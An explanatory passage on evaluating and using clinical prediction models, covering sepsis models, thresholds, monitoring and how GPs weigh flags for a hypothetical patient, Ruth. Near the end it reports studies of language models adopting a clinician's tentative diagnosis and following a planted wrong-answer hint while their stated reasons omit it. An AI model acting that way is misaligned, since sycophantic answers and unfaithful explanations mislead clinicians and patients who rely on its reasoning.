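Calibration needs its own test because a model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong risks. At the Dutch hospital where the AUC was at least 0.80, there were 1.4 to 1.5 times as many cases of sepsis as the model had predicted. One possible reason is that 37% of these hospital patients had sepsis, far more than a GP would see. If Ruth's model were wrong by the same factor, a patient with a true risk of 6% would get a score of about 4%, and her GP would receive no flag. Developers can often correct this by rescaling the scores on local data, but rescaling doesn't change the order of the patients, so it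 can't improve a model that ranks them badly.

All of these tests can use old records. In a silent run, a hospital instead connects the model to its live system and stores the scores without showing them to clinicians. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes this as testing in the intended setting without affecting anyone's care. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did a silent run of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the model scored 1,052 admissions over six months.

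A silent run often exposes mundane problems. Suppose the nurse weighs Ruth in month 14 but types in the result a week later. A test on old records would include that weight, but the live system would compute her score without it. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, a 2026 editorial, also points out that external tests on old records can't show whether a model's inputs will be available when clinicians need the prediction. A silent run can also show that the model would raise more flags than the staff could handle.

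The main drawback is the long wait for results. Sepsis develops within hours or days, but Ruth's model predicts cancer over 12 months, so her practice would have to wait a year after the last score to count the cases. If the practice had 30 patients a year with new diabetes and weight loss, and 3% of them had cancer, it would see about one case a year, so dozens of practices would have to pool their results. *The silent trial* lists enough patients, AI expertise and data storage among the conditions for success.

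There are no agreed rules for silent runs. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that hospitals vary hugely in how they conduct them and what they measure. A buyer who hears that a tool has passed a silent run should ask how long the run lasted, how many cases it included and what would have counted as failure.

### How many models get that far

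Most published models for general practice have not been tested outside the data that produced them. In *Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care*, Hunik, Chaabouni and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 papers on AI models that used GP records to predict a diagnosis. Only two papers reported testing a model on outside data in primary care. The reviewers rated none of the 15 as having a low risk of bias, often because the papers left out basic information such as how the researchers had handled missing data.

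Chalati, Shirvankar and colleagues (2025) reviewed models that detect undiagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, in *Are Machine Learning methods effective in detecting undiagnosed atrial fibrillation*. Four of the 16 studies included an external test. Both reviews searched only for work published up to 2023, so newer models may have a better record. Pollington and colleagues, whose search ran to March 2025, found external tests for 17 of 48 prediction models (35%), but most of those models used hospital data.

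### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold score of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 patients with sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33%, and about one flag in eight was correct. Even the correct flags often added little, because most of those patients got antibiotics in time. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

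Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports Epic's objections that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. The first objection holds only if the hospitals using the model had calibrated it themselves. The second concerns the choice of label. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that a definition based only on billing codes was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it relied partly on doctors' suspicions of sepsis.

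The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a later study of nine hospitals. The study found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, and also at those where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of organ damage as well as a suspected infection. Hospitals can also retrain the new version on their own records.

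Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested a sepsis prediction model at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it first (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). They used 227,091 hospital visits and, for each system, found the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a reliable score |
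|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the first, whose AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and whose positive predictive value ranged from 7% to 14%. The new model also kept most of its accuracy on predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used for suspected sepsis).

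All four health systems used the same product, but their thresholds differed widely. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its flags were correct than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour of a visit unless a blood count result is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour without a blood count, so the study excluded them. The model's sensitivity was 60% among the remaining 70%, so it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases.

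Estimates of how often the flags are right also depend on what the researchers count. For their main results, Wong and colleagues treated each visit as one case and checked whether the score ever passed the threshold, and the results in the table by age count cases the same way. But a nurse who gets a flag at 3 pm wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis in the next few hours. Tuttle and colleagues calculated how often the flags were right both per visit and for the few hours after a flag.

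| | Counting each visit once | Counting repeated predictions |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False flags for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The usual method overstates how well the model performs. For patients with sepsis, it uses only the highest score in the eight hours before the illness began, so earlier false alarms about the same patients don't count. Patients without sepsis also had less time to trigger a false flag, because they typically stayed less than five hours, compared with almost a week for those with it. The second method is flawed too, because its results depend on how far ahead the researchers look. Tuttle and colleagues also tested the version of the model that hospitals have not retrained, which probably lowered both AUCs.

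Many hospitals mute the model for some hours after a flag, to spare staff repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a flag too early, and muting then suppresses the later flags that would have come at the right time. A hospital that wants to mute flags should test the model with muting on.

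TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a 2026 analysis that combined 22 studies of Epic's models and found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models. That reply is fair, given the evidence from the four health systems, but the analysis also found that Epic's own accuracy figures were consistently higher than those from outside studies.

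### One model, two thresholds

Suppose a health organisation runs a model on 10,000 patients, 50 of whom have an undiagnosed illness. The organisation can choose a low threshold, A, or a high one, B.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| True flags | 40 | 25 |
| False flags | 498 | about 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.4% | 20% |
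| Ill patients missed | 10 | 25 |

The model and its AUC are the same in both columns. A finds 15 more ill patients than B and wrongly flags about 398 more well ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a false flag is compared with a missed illness, and none of the five accuracy measures accounts for that comparison.

Net benefit does include it. Let p be the risk at which one would just act. For Ruth's GP, this would be the risk of cancer at which a scan is barely worth its cost, discomfort and worry. Then

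net benefit = true flags − false flags × p/(1 − p)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the harm of a false flag divided by the benefit of a true one, where p is the lowest risk at which someone would act. Someone who sets p at 5% accepts 95 unnecessary scans to find 5 ill patients, or 19 for each one. The harm of a false flag is therefore 1/19, or 0.053, of the benefit of a true one. If p is 3%, the ratio is 3/97, or 0.031.

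| | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|
| p = 3% | 40 − 497.5 × 0.0309 = 24.6 | 25 − 99.5 × 0.0309 = 21.9 |
| p = 5% | 40 − 497.5 × 0.0526 = 13.8 | 25 − 99.5 × 0.0526 = 19.8 |

A net benefit of 24.6 is equivalent to finding 24.6 ill patients with no false flags. A is better for someone who would act at 3%, and B for someone who would act at 5%. Their net benefits are equal when p is about 3.6%. This is also the share of ill people among the patients whom only A flags (15 out of 413), so the choice between A and B depends on whether those 413 people should have the test.

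Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so a tool is worth using only if its net benefit is above zero. Threshold A's net benefit falls below zero when p is above 7.4%, its positive predictive value. A doctor who would order the test only at a risk of 10% or more would therefore be better off with no tool than with threshold A.

In decision curve analysis, researchers plot the net benefit for a range of values of p. *Predicting sepsis prognosis using deep learning with routine biomarkers* uses this method, which is still unusual in this field. Pollington and colleagues found no assessment of clinical usefulness in any of the 62 studies they reviewed. Net benefit is also a limited measure, because it treats all false flags as equally harmful and assumes that finding the illness earlier helps the patient, which only a trial can show.

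If a model is well calibrated, the best threshold is p. Whoever set 5% at Ruth's practice therefore decided, perhaps without realising it, that finding one cancer justifies up to 19 unnecessary investigations among patients whose scores are close to the threshold. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so a hospital can't set the threshold at p until it has worked out from its own patients what risk a score of 14 or 37 represents.

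### Who should choose the threshold

Choosing p requires judgements about harm to patients and about workload. A false flag can lead to worry and further tests, while a tumour that isn't flagged may grow for another six months. If each flag takes a GP 20 minutes, A requires about 179 hours of work and B about 42. Those hours come out of other patients' appointments, so the workload can also harm people the model never flagged.

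The vendor often suggests a threshold, and the hospital makes the final choice. According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic recommended a score of 25 for a first evaluation of its new sepsis model and left the final threshold to each health system. It is less clear who inside the hospital decides. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, asked US hospitals that use predictive models who was accountable for evaluating them. A special committee was the most common answer (66%), followed by department leaders (60%), and 41% named IT staff. About three-quarters named more than one group. The question was about evaluation in general, so a hospital could name several accountable groups even if none of them had chosen the threshold.

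A developer is poorly placed to set p because it doesn't know how long patients in Ruth's town wait for a scan. The clinicians who receive the flags know this, but they have a reason to prefer a high threshold, since every flag adds to their work and they never see the patients who go unflagged. Both kinds of error harm patients, who disagree about which is worse. Ruth might want a scan at a risk of 2%, while another patient might refuse one at 10%.

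A low threshold lets more of these patients discuss the matter with their GP, whereas a high one means the organisation has already decided for them, without the patient or the GP knowing there was anything to decide. This is a good argument for a low threshold when the illness is serious and a conversation takes little time. It is much weaker on a hospital ward where nurses already get 24 false flags for each true one, because staff who stop reading the flags will miss the true ones too.

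There is also a case for making part of the choice nationally. The harm of a missed pancreatic cancer is much the same in any town, and it would be hard to justify flagging Ruth at one practice and not at the next. Capacity does vary, so it would be sensible for a national group that includes patients and GPs to set p on the basis of harm, and for local organisations to say openly when a shortage of scans or staff forces them to use a higher threshold. Either way, the organisation should record the value of p, the reasons for it and who chose it, so that others can challenge it.

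### After launch

A model that passes every test can still get worse as patients, equipment and coding habits change, so hospitals need to keep checking it. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes comparing each prediction with the outcome once it is known, which would reveal a gradual loss of calibration.

*SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example monitoring plan in which staff review the model's calibration and its AUC in each subgroup every three months. They validate the model again if the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10% or the AUC drops below 0.72. Fixing these limits in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad quarter.

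A harder problem is that clinicians act on the flags, which changes the outcomes the hospital later uses to judge the model. At threshold A, suppose each of the 50 ill patients would develop a preventable complication if left untreated. Doctors treat everyone the model flags and prevent half of the 40 complications in that group. The records now contain 20 complications among the flagged patients and 10 among the rest. The positive predictive value appears to have fallen from 7.4% to 3.7%, and sensitivity from 80% to 67%, although the model is as good as before. If treatment had prevented all 40, sensitivity would appear to be zero.

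Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the apparent positive predictive value was about 65% too low and the apparent sensitivity about 40% too low. They warn that a hospital could abandon a model because it works. Retraining on these records would also be risky, because the new model would learn to associate the warning signs with good outcomes.

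The error can also go the other way and make the model look better than it is. A sepsis flag may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the flag can help create the label it is scored against. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model's launch, but all four systems had already been using the old model. In Ruth's case, a flag leads to a scan, which may find a tumour that would not otherwise have been found within the 12-month window. Similar tumours in patients without a flag stay hidden, so they are not counted as misses.

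Each of the remedies that Ansari and colleagues consider has a drawback:

- A hospital can hide the score for a random sample of patients and judge the model on them. This is the most reliable method, but it is hard to defend once clinicians depend on the tool.
- It can track whether patients do better overall, though a change might come from the season, a new drug or staff who ignore the flags.
- It can add treatment to the model as an input. This may make matters worse, because doctors treat the sickest patients and the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger.
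- It can estimate how many complications the treatment prevented and correct the figures. This is Ansari and colleagues' own proposal, and it worked well in their simulations, but it requires knowing everything that affects both who gets treated and who gets ill.

The last method also works only for models that make one prediction per patient or visit, so it would not suit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

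Sources differ on how much hospitals monitor their models. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 79% of hospitals using predictive models said they had evaluated or monitored at least some of them after launch, and 58% said they did so for most or all. *From Algorithm to Bedside* claims that most clinical AI tools never get a systematic re-evaluation. Both could be true, since a hospital that checked its models once could answer yes to the survey. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test models on their own patients.

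*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change or retire their models in practice. Organisations may be slow to retire a model. In August 2025, about three years after the second version of the Epic model came out, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first, which did worse than the second at all four health systems and at every threshold.

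## Weighing a suggestion about one patient

At the month 14 review, Ruth's GP opens her record and finds a notice that she may have pancreatic cancer. Ruth has come to talk about her diabetes, and the GP has about ten minutes. Most of the steps below take a few questions and a look at a few entries in her record.

1. Check that the tool suits this patient and this question. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review, makes this the surgeon's first task with any risk model. Ruth's GP needs to know whether the developers tested theirs on general practice patients of her age, and whether it looks for a cancer she has now or one she may get later.
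2. Check the inputs for errors and gaps. If the nurse in month 1 meant to type 64 kg and typed 74, Ruth has gained weight and the pattern disappears. An older weight in the record, or Ruth's own memory, would settle that quickly.
3. Form a view without the flag, or recall an earlier one. The notice appeared before the GP had thought about Ruth's weight, so a fully independent opinion is no longer possible. The GP can still reread the month 10 note and consider what they would have done today without the notice.
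4. Ask about whatever the tool had no data on, such as today's examination, Ruth's own account and anything that nobody wrote down. When did she start eating less, and did she mean to?
5. Choose whether to test, treat, wait or dismiss the flag. Immediate treatment can make sense for suspected sepsis, where delay is dangerous, but not for suspected pancreatic cancer. A decision to wait needs a date for the next check and a list of symptoms that should bring Ruth back sooner.
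6. Agree the choice with Ruth.
7. Record the choice and the reasons for it.

A patient's symptoms may still need attention after a clinician dismisses a flag. If the 74 kg was a typing error, there is no longer a basis for the flag, but Ruth's poor appetite still needs an explanation.

Forming a view first matters even more with a language model, because the clinician's opinion can change the model's answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a loop in which a clinician mentions a tentative diagnosis, the model adopts it, and its confident reply then seems to prove the clinician right. The paper suggests asking the model a neutral question and writing down both opinions before discussing a diagnosis with it. Nobody has yet tested whether this works, but it takes little effort.

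### Updating the probability

Ruth's score is 6%, but many tools show the clinician only a flag. Suppose her GP sees only a flag, and 7.4% of the tool's flags are correct, as at the lower threshold in the earlier example. The GP can convert that 7.4% to odds (the chance of having the condition divided by the chance of not having it) and then combine those odds with a new test result.

odds = p / (1 − p)

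new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often a result occurs in people with the condition and in people without it. For a positive result, it is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). *Screening for Alcohol Problems* gives the example of a questionnaire with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 84%, so a positive result multiplies the odds of the condition by 0.85/0.16, or 5.3. For a negative result, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity.

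Suppose Ruth's follow-up test has a sensitivity of about 82% and a specificity of about 92%. A positive result then multiplies the odds by 10, and a negative one by 0.2.

| New information | Odds before | Multiplier | Odds after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 0.080 | 10 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Negative test | 0.080 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| Weight loss, which the model already used | 0.080 | 3 | 0.24 | 19% (false) |

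Counting people gives the same answer. The tool flagged 40 patients with the cancer and 498 without it. The test would be positive for about 33 of the 40 and 41 of the 498, so 33 of the 74 people with a positive result, or 45%, would have the cancer.

The probability after a test depends heavily on the probability before it, which is why even such a good test can leave the result below 50%. *Validation of a screening score model to predict the development of retinopathy* does the same calculation for an eye disease of premature babies. Of the 163 babies in the study, 42% had the disease. A positive screen multiplied the odds by only 4.4, yet it raised the probability to 76%. A negative screen lowered it to 13%, still well above the 7.4% Ruth's GP started with.

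A negative test wouldn't quite clear Ruth either. Her remaining risk of 1.6% would still be above the 0.5–1% reported for people with new diabetes in general, so it would be sensible to weigh her again in a few weeks.

If the GP can see a well-calibrated score for the patient, it is a better starting point than 7.4%, which is an average over everyone the tool flags. If the score were 6%, a positive test would raise the probability to 39%.

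### Counting the same evidence twice

The last row of the table shows an easy mistake. The GP reads the flag, then notices that Ruth has lost 8 kg and triples the odds because weight loss is a warning sign. But the model flagged her partly because of that weight loss, so tripling the odds counts it twice. Her probability is still 7.4%, and a GP who believes it is 19% may push for a more invasive test than she needs.

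Ruth's poor appetite is new evidence because nobody recorded it, but it overlaps with her weight loss, since people who eat less lose weight. Suppose loss of appetite triples the odds among people with new diabetes in general but only doubles them among those who have also lost weight. The GP should then double the odds, which gives a probability of about 14%. Studies seldom report the smaller multiplier, so in practice the GP has to make a cautious guess.

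The same reasoning can lower the estimate. If Ruth says she has been dieting since month 1, her weight loss is much less suspicious. If it had tripled the odds in her score, the GP could divide by 3, which gives about 2.6%. This is rough, because models don't always combine their inputs by multiplication.

*Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* examines a tool that predicts which cancer patients will die within six months. A nurse practitioner in the study described taking the tool's number and then adding her own judgement and clinical data. This is a good approach as long as the tool hasn't already used the data she adds.

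A flag can also seem to confirm a suspicion that rests on the same facts. Suppose that the GP's own evidence would multiply the odds by 4, that the model's evidence would too, and that weight loss accounts for a factor of 2 in each. Weight loss should count only once, so together they justify a factor of 8, but a GP who treats the flag as independent evidence will arrive at 16. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this mistake of treating agreement as independent support. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* reports that clinicians looked for agreement with their own judgement, among other things, before relying on the model.

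The best evidence that experts make this mistake comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when judged against a panel of specialists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. The explanation that best fit the data was that they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same image. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists more accurate. This supports spending Ruth's ten minutes on information the model lacked.

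*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a more accurate AI can make people less accurate if they ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's. For someone who also gives the AI full weight, this can happen once they already hold more than half of the AI's evidence. A little distrust then helps by partly cancelling the double counting. This is a general model of decisions, not a clinical study, and a GP who knows what went into the score has a better remedy than distrust.

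### What a GP can review

Vendors often say that clinicians can review the basis of a suggestion, a phrase that also matters in US law. Longer records are harder to review than Ruth's, which has only four visits. The typical US veteran in the pancreatic cancer study had 188 diagnosis codes, which form 17,578 possible pairs, without counting differences in order and timing. Nobody can read through all those pairs and confirm that the answer should be 6%.

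A GP can still check the most important facts, ask how often such flags have been right, and judge the case on evidence the model lacked. Software may help by offering four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | What Ruth's GP could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of influential factors | Whether the facts are correct, and which ones not to count again | Whether a factor causes the disease, and whether a retrained model would give the same list |
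| Similar past patients | How many there were, how many had cancer, and how closely they resemble Ruth | Whether treatment changed their outcomes, and how many had a cancer that nobody found |
| Links to source notes | Whether each statement matches an entry | What the summary omitted |
| A language model's stated reasons | Whether the facts are true and the argument makes medical sense | Whether those reasons produced the answer |

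For Ruth, a list of factors might read "weight loss, metformin, age". Its best use is probably to show the GP that the model has already counted the weight loss, so the GP shouldn't count it again. The order of the list means less than it seems. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can at once be true to the model, stable when developers retrain it, and complete.

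Ruth's diabetes code, her blood sugar result and her metformin prescription carry nearly the same information, so two equally good models may rely on different ones. If they do, an accurate ranking of these inputs must differ between the models, and a single ranking for both has to misdescribe one model or call the inputs tied. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over at least 25 models nearly eliminates the reversals, but some inputs are then reported as tied.

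*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) gives a clinical example. The two blood pressure readings ranked as the most important inputs in one model trained on data from the Framingham heart study, but at the bottom in some of the others. These studies ranked inputs for a whole model, but rankings for one patient probably have the same weakness.

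Looking at similar past patients is closer to how doctors reason than reading a bare score. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, proposes that software show a group of comparable patients and what happened to them instead. In an invented example, the software shows that 78% of 412 earlier patients developed the outcome within 48 hours. The clinician could ask how many of them had taken a drug that harms the kidneys, or restrict the group to people with advanced kidney disease and see a new percentage.

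For Ruth, the software might find 400 people with new diabetes and falling weight, 24 of whom were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer within a year. That is the same 6%, but the GP can now see how many patients the figure is based on. The GP might also want to see only those who had lost their appetite. If that left 20 people, there would probably be no more than two cases, which is too few to tell a 2% risk from a 10% risk.

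Somebody also has to decide what "similar" means. Zheng points out that the best comparison group for predicting kidney injury may be the wrong one for heart failure in the same patient. Zheng also proposes checking the group's size, so that the software gives no answer when there are too few comparable patients. Zheng hypothesizes that clinicians would make better decisions with such groups than with scores, but leaves this for others to test. I expect the benefit to depend on whether the software also uses the group to make its prediction, because a group found afterwards can make a score look plausible without showing how the software produced it.

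Links to source notes suit language models that summarise records. A GP who clicks on "has lost weight since receiving advice" would find the advice in month 10 and the 66 kg in month 14, and could see that nobody weighed Ruth in month 10. To be useful in a ten-minute appointment, a link has to lead to the exact entry. Zhang, Chen and Commodore-Mensah (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, note that citations in clinical question-answering systems often point to broad texts that busy clinicians can't check efficiently. When they tested 14 models on clinical guidelines, they therefore required a word-for-word quotation behind every claim and checked whether the quotation supported it.

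Software can do part of this checking. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a system that splits a summary into separate statements and marks each as supported or not supported by the record. This kind of check can't find omissions, so the researchers were right to have clinicians judge completeness separately.

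The reasons a language model gives for its answer are easy to read but unreliable. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six mostly small models 150 medical exam questions and asked which clinical facts had mattered. They then removed each of those facts from the question and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time, and 19.2% when the fact was a symptom. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on three commercial models, including ChatGPT-5. Removing a step of the reasoning changed the answer about 10% of the time.

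These figures probably make the explanations look worse than they are. A GP with four good reasons to suspect cancer would still suspect it after losing one, and the lost reason would still have been a real one. Another experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is stronger evidence against relying on the explanations. They added a line to each question saying that a wrong answer was correct, and the models chose that answer 74–85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these explanations, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. If Ruth's GP typed "I think it's just her diet", a model might agree and give several medical reasons without mentioning the GP's remark. Newer models may do better, but the GP can't tell from the explanation whether they do.

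### Why 45% can lead to different decisions

Suppose that Ruth's follow-up test is positive and that her probability is exactly 45%. The next step might be a biopsy, in which a doctor passes a needle into the pancreas. By the reasoning used earlier for thresholds, it is worth doing when

probability > harm / (harm + benefit)

Ruth is fairly healthy and would want an operation. If she thinks the benefit of finding a treatable cancer is nine times the harm of an unnecessary biopsy, her threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Her probability of 45% is above that, so she should have the biopsy. A man of 86 with severe heart failure might have the same probability, but surgery would be too dangerous for him, so a diagnosis would mainly help him plan, and the biopsy itself is riskier. If the harm outweighs the benefit by 3 to 2, his threshold is 60%, and he is better off without the biopsy. Someone as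 fit as Ruth might also decline because she doesn't want to spend a year on treatment that may fail. A more accurate probability would not settle how each patient should weigh the benefit against the harm.

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the point with a boy of 14 who is short but has no clear hormone deficiency. Growth hormone would mean two years of daily injections for little or no extra height. The boy may think even a chance of 2 cm is worth it, while his doctor gives more weight to rare side effects, and the insurer may disagree with both. The article shows how instructions can steer GPT-4 to consider the case as the doctor, the insurer or the parents. A language model's "biopsy recommended" therefore combines a probability with somebody's values, which may not be Ruth's.

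One formal way to measure a patient's values is the standard gamble, in which the patient chooses between living in poorer health for certain and a gamble on full health or death. The interviewer changes the odds until the patient has no preference. Yu and colleagues warn that such methods take time and that the wording can influence the answers. In a short appointment, the GP can instead ask Ruth what she would want to do if the test found something, and whether she worries more about a missed cancer or unnecessary tests.

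### What to tell the patient

If the flag is a reason for the scan, Ruth needs to know about it, because she can't properly agree to a test without knowing why her GP suggests it. The GP might tell her that the practice uses software to look for patterns in records, that her weight and blood sugar fit one of them, and that of 100 people it picks out, about 7 have pancreatic cancer and 93 don't. The surgical review recommends giving plain counts like this, with the period stated and the uncertainty made clear. It also says that software should not infer patients' preferences from their demographic data, or rank the options in a way that hides a value judgement.

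If the GP finds a typing error and dismisses the flag, there is less reason to tell Ruth. Doctors use many calculators without mentioning them, and the news could worry her for no reason. But she may be able to read her record online, and finding the word "cancer" there without an explanation would be worse. I think the GP should mention the flag briefly.

Some patients want a say earlier than this. For *Patients’ Views on AI for Risk Prediction in Shared Decision-Making*, researchers interviewed 20 people who had had knee replacements, and the patients saw whether to use AI at all as one of their choices. By the time a flag appears in Ruth's record, the software has already scored her, so a practice that takes this wish seriously would have to tell patients about the tool in advance and let them opt out. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical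 Decision Support*, call for policies on transparency and consent, although they discuss AI that generates text, not risk scores.

The GP should also be careful with any message that software drafts for Ruth. Dullabh and colleagues cite a study in which primary care doctors reviewed AI-written patient messages that contained errors. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty messages unedited.

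It isn't clear that AI improves these conversations in general. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a systematic review of 39 publications on AI in collaborative care planning, which differed too much to give an overall estimate of benefit. A second review covered 26 studies and found that patients often considered AI decision aids understandable and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information, missing risk factors and too much or too little treatment.

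### The harms of a false flag

At 7.4%, the model flags about 12 well people for every ill one. Most of the harm to the well people is worry, which may last for weeks if there is a queue for scans. If all 498 of them had the follow-up test, about 41 would get a positive result and might go on to a biopsy, which carries a small risk of bleeding or an inflamed pancreas. A scan can also reveal a harmless cyst or a spot on another organ, leading to years of check-ups. The test would miss about 7 of the 40 people with the cancer, and some of them might ignore later symptoms because they had a clear result.

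If a false flag leads the GP to enter a code for suspected pancreatic cancer, the code may also stay on Ruth's record long after a scan has found nothing. A doctor in another town might read it as part of her history, and an insurer might ask about it. If developers count such codes as cases, the next model's training data could wrongly label Ruth as a cancer case. The GP can avoid most of this by recording the flag as a flag, without a diagnosis code, and adding the outcome once it is known.

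According to the surgical review, the record of a shared decision should contain the estimate, its limits, the alternatives and the reason for the choice. The GP should add the name and version of the tool, any input that turned out to be wrong, and anything Ruth said that the tool had no data on. If they settle on a scan, the entry could be short: "Software flag for pancreatic cancer, about 7 in 100 correct. Weight confirmed at 66 kg. Poor appetite since month 7, before any diet. Discussed scan now or repeat weight in four weeks. Ruth prefers scan, would want surgery if needed."

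A clinician who dismisses a flag should record the reason with the same care. "Dismissed" alone is of little use to the next clinician, who may see the same flag in a month. "Dismissed, month 1 weight should be 64 kg" lets the practice correct the record, so the software stops flagging Ruth for weight loss that didn't happen.

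## What happened when clinicians used the suggestions

Ruth's GP checked her weights, asked about her appetite and took care not to count her weight loss twice. A clinician at the end of a long day may do none of this. Researchers have two ways of studying what clinicians do with suggestions. In experiments, clinicians work through written cases with known answers, so researchers can plant a wrong suggestion without endangering anyone. In trials, clinicians use a tool with real patients, which is the only way to find out whether patients benefit.

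### Wrong predictions and the explanations beside them

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of the first kind. In it, 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was the cause.

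Each clinician saw two cases without AI and then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw, as an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on.

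| What the clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age. A clinician who understood this could have rejected the prediction. But a heat map shows only where the model found its evidence, so the clinician has to work out why the model relied on that area and whether it should have.

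Later studies of explanations had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the scan areas the predictions were based on. The further gain from the map was too small to distinguish from chance.

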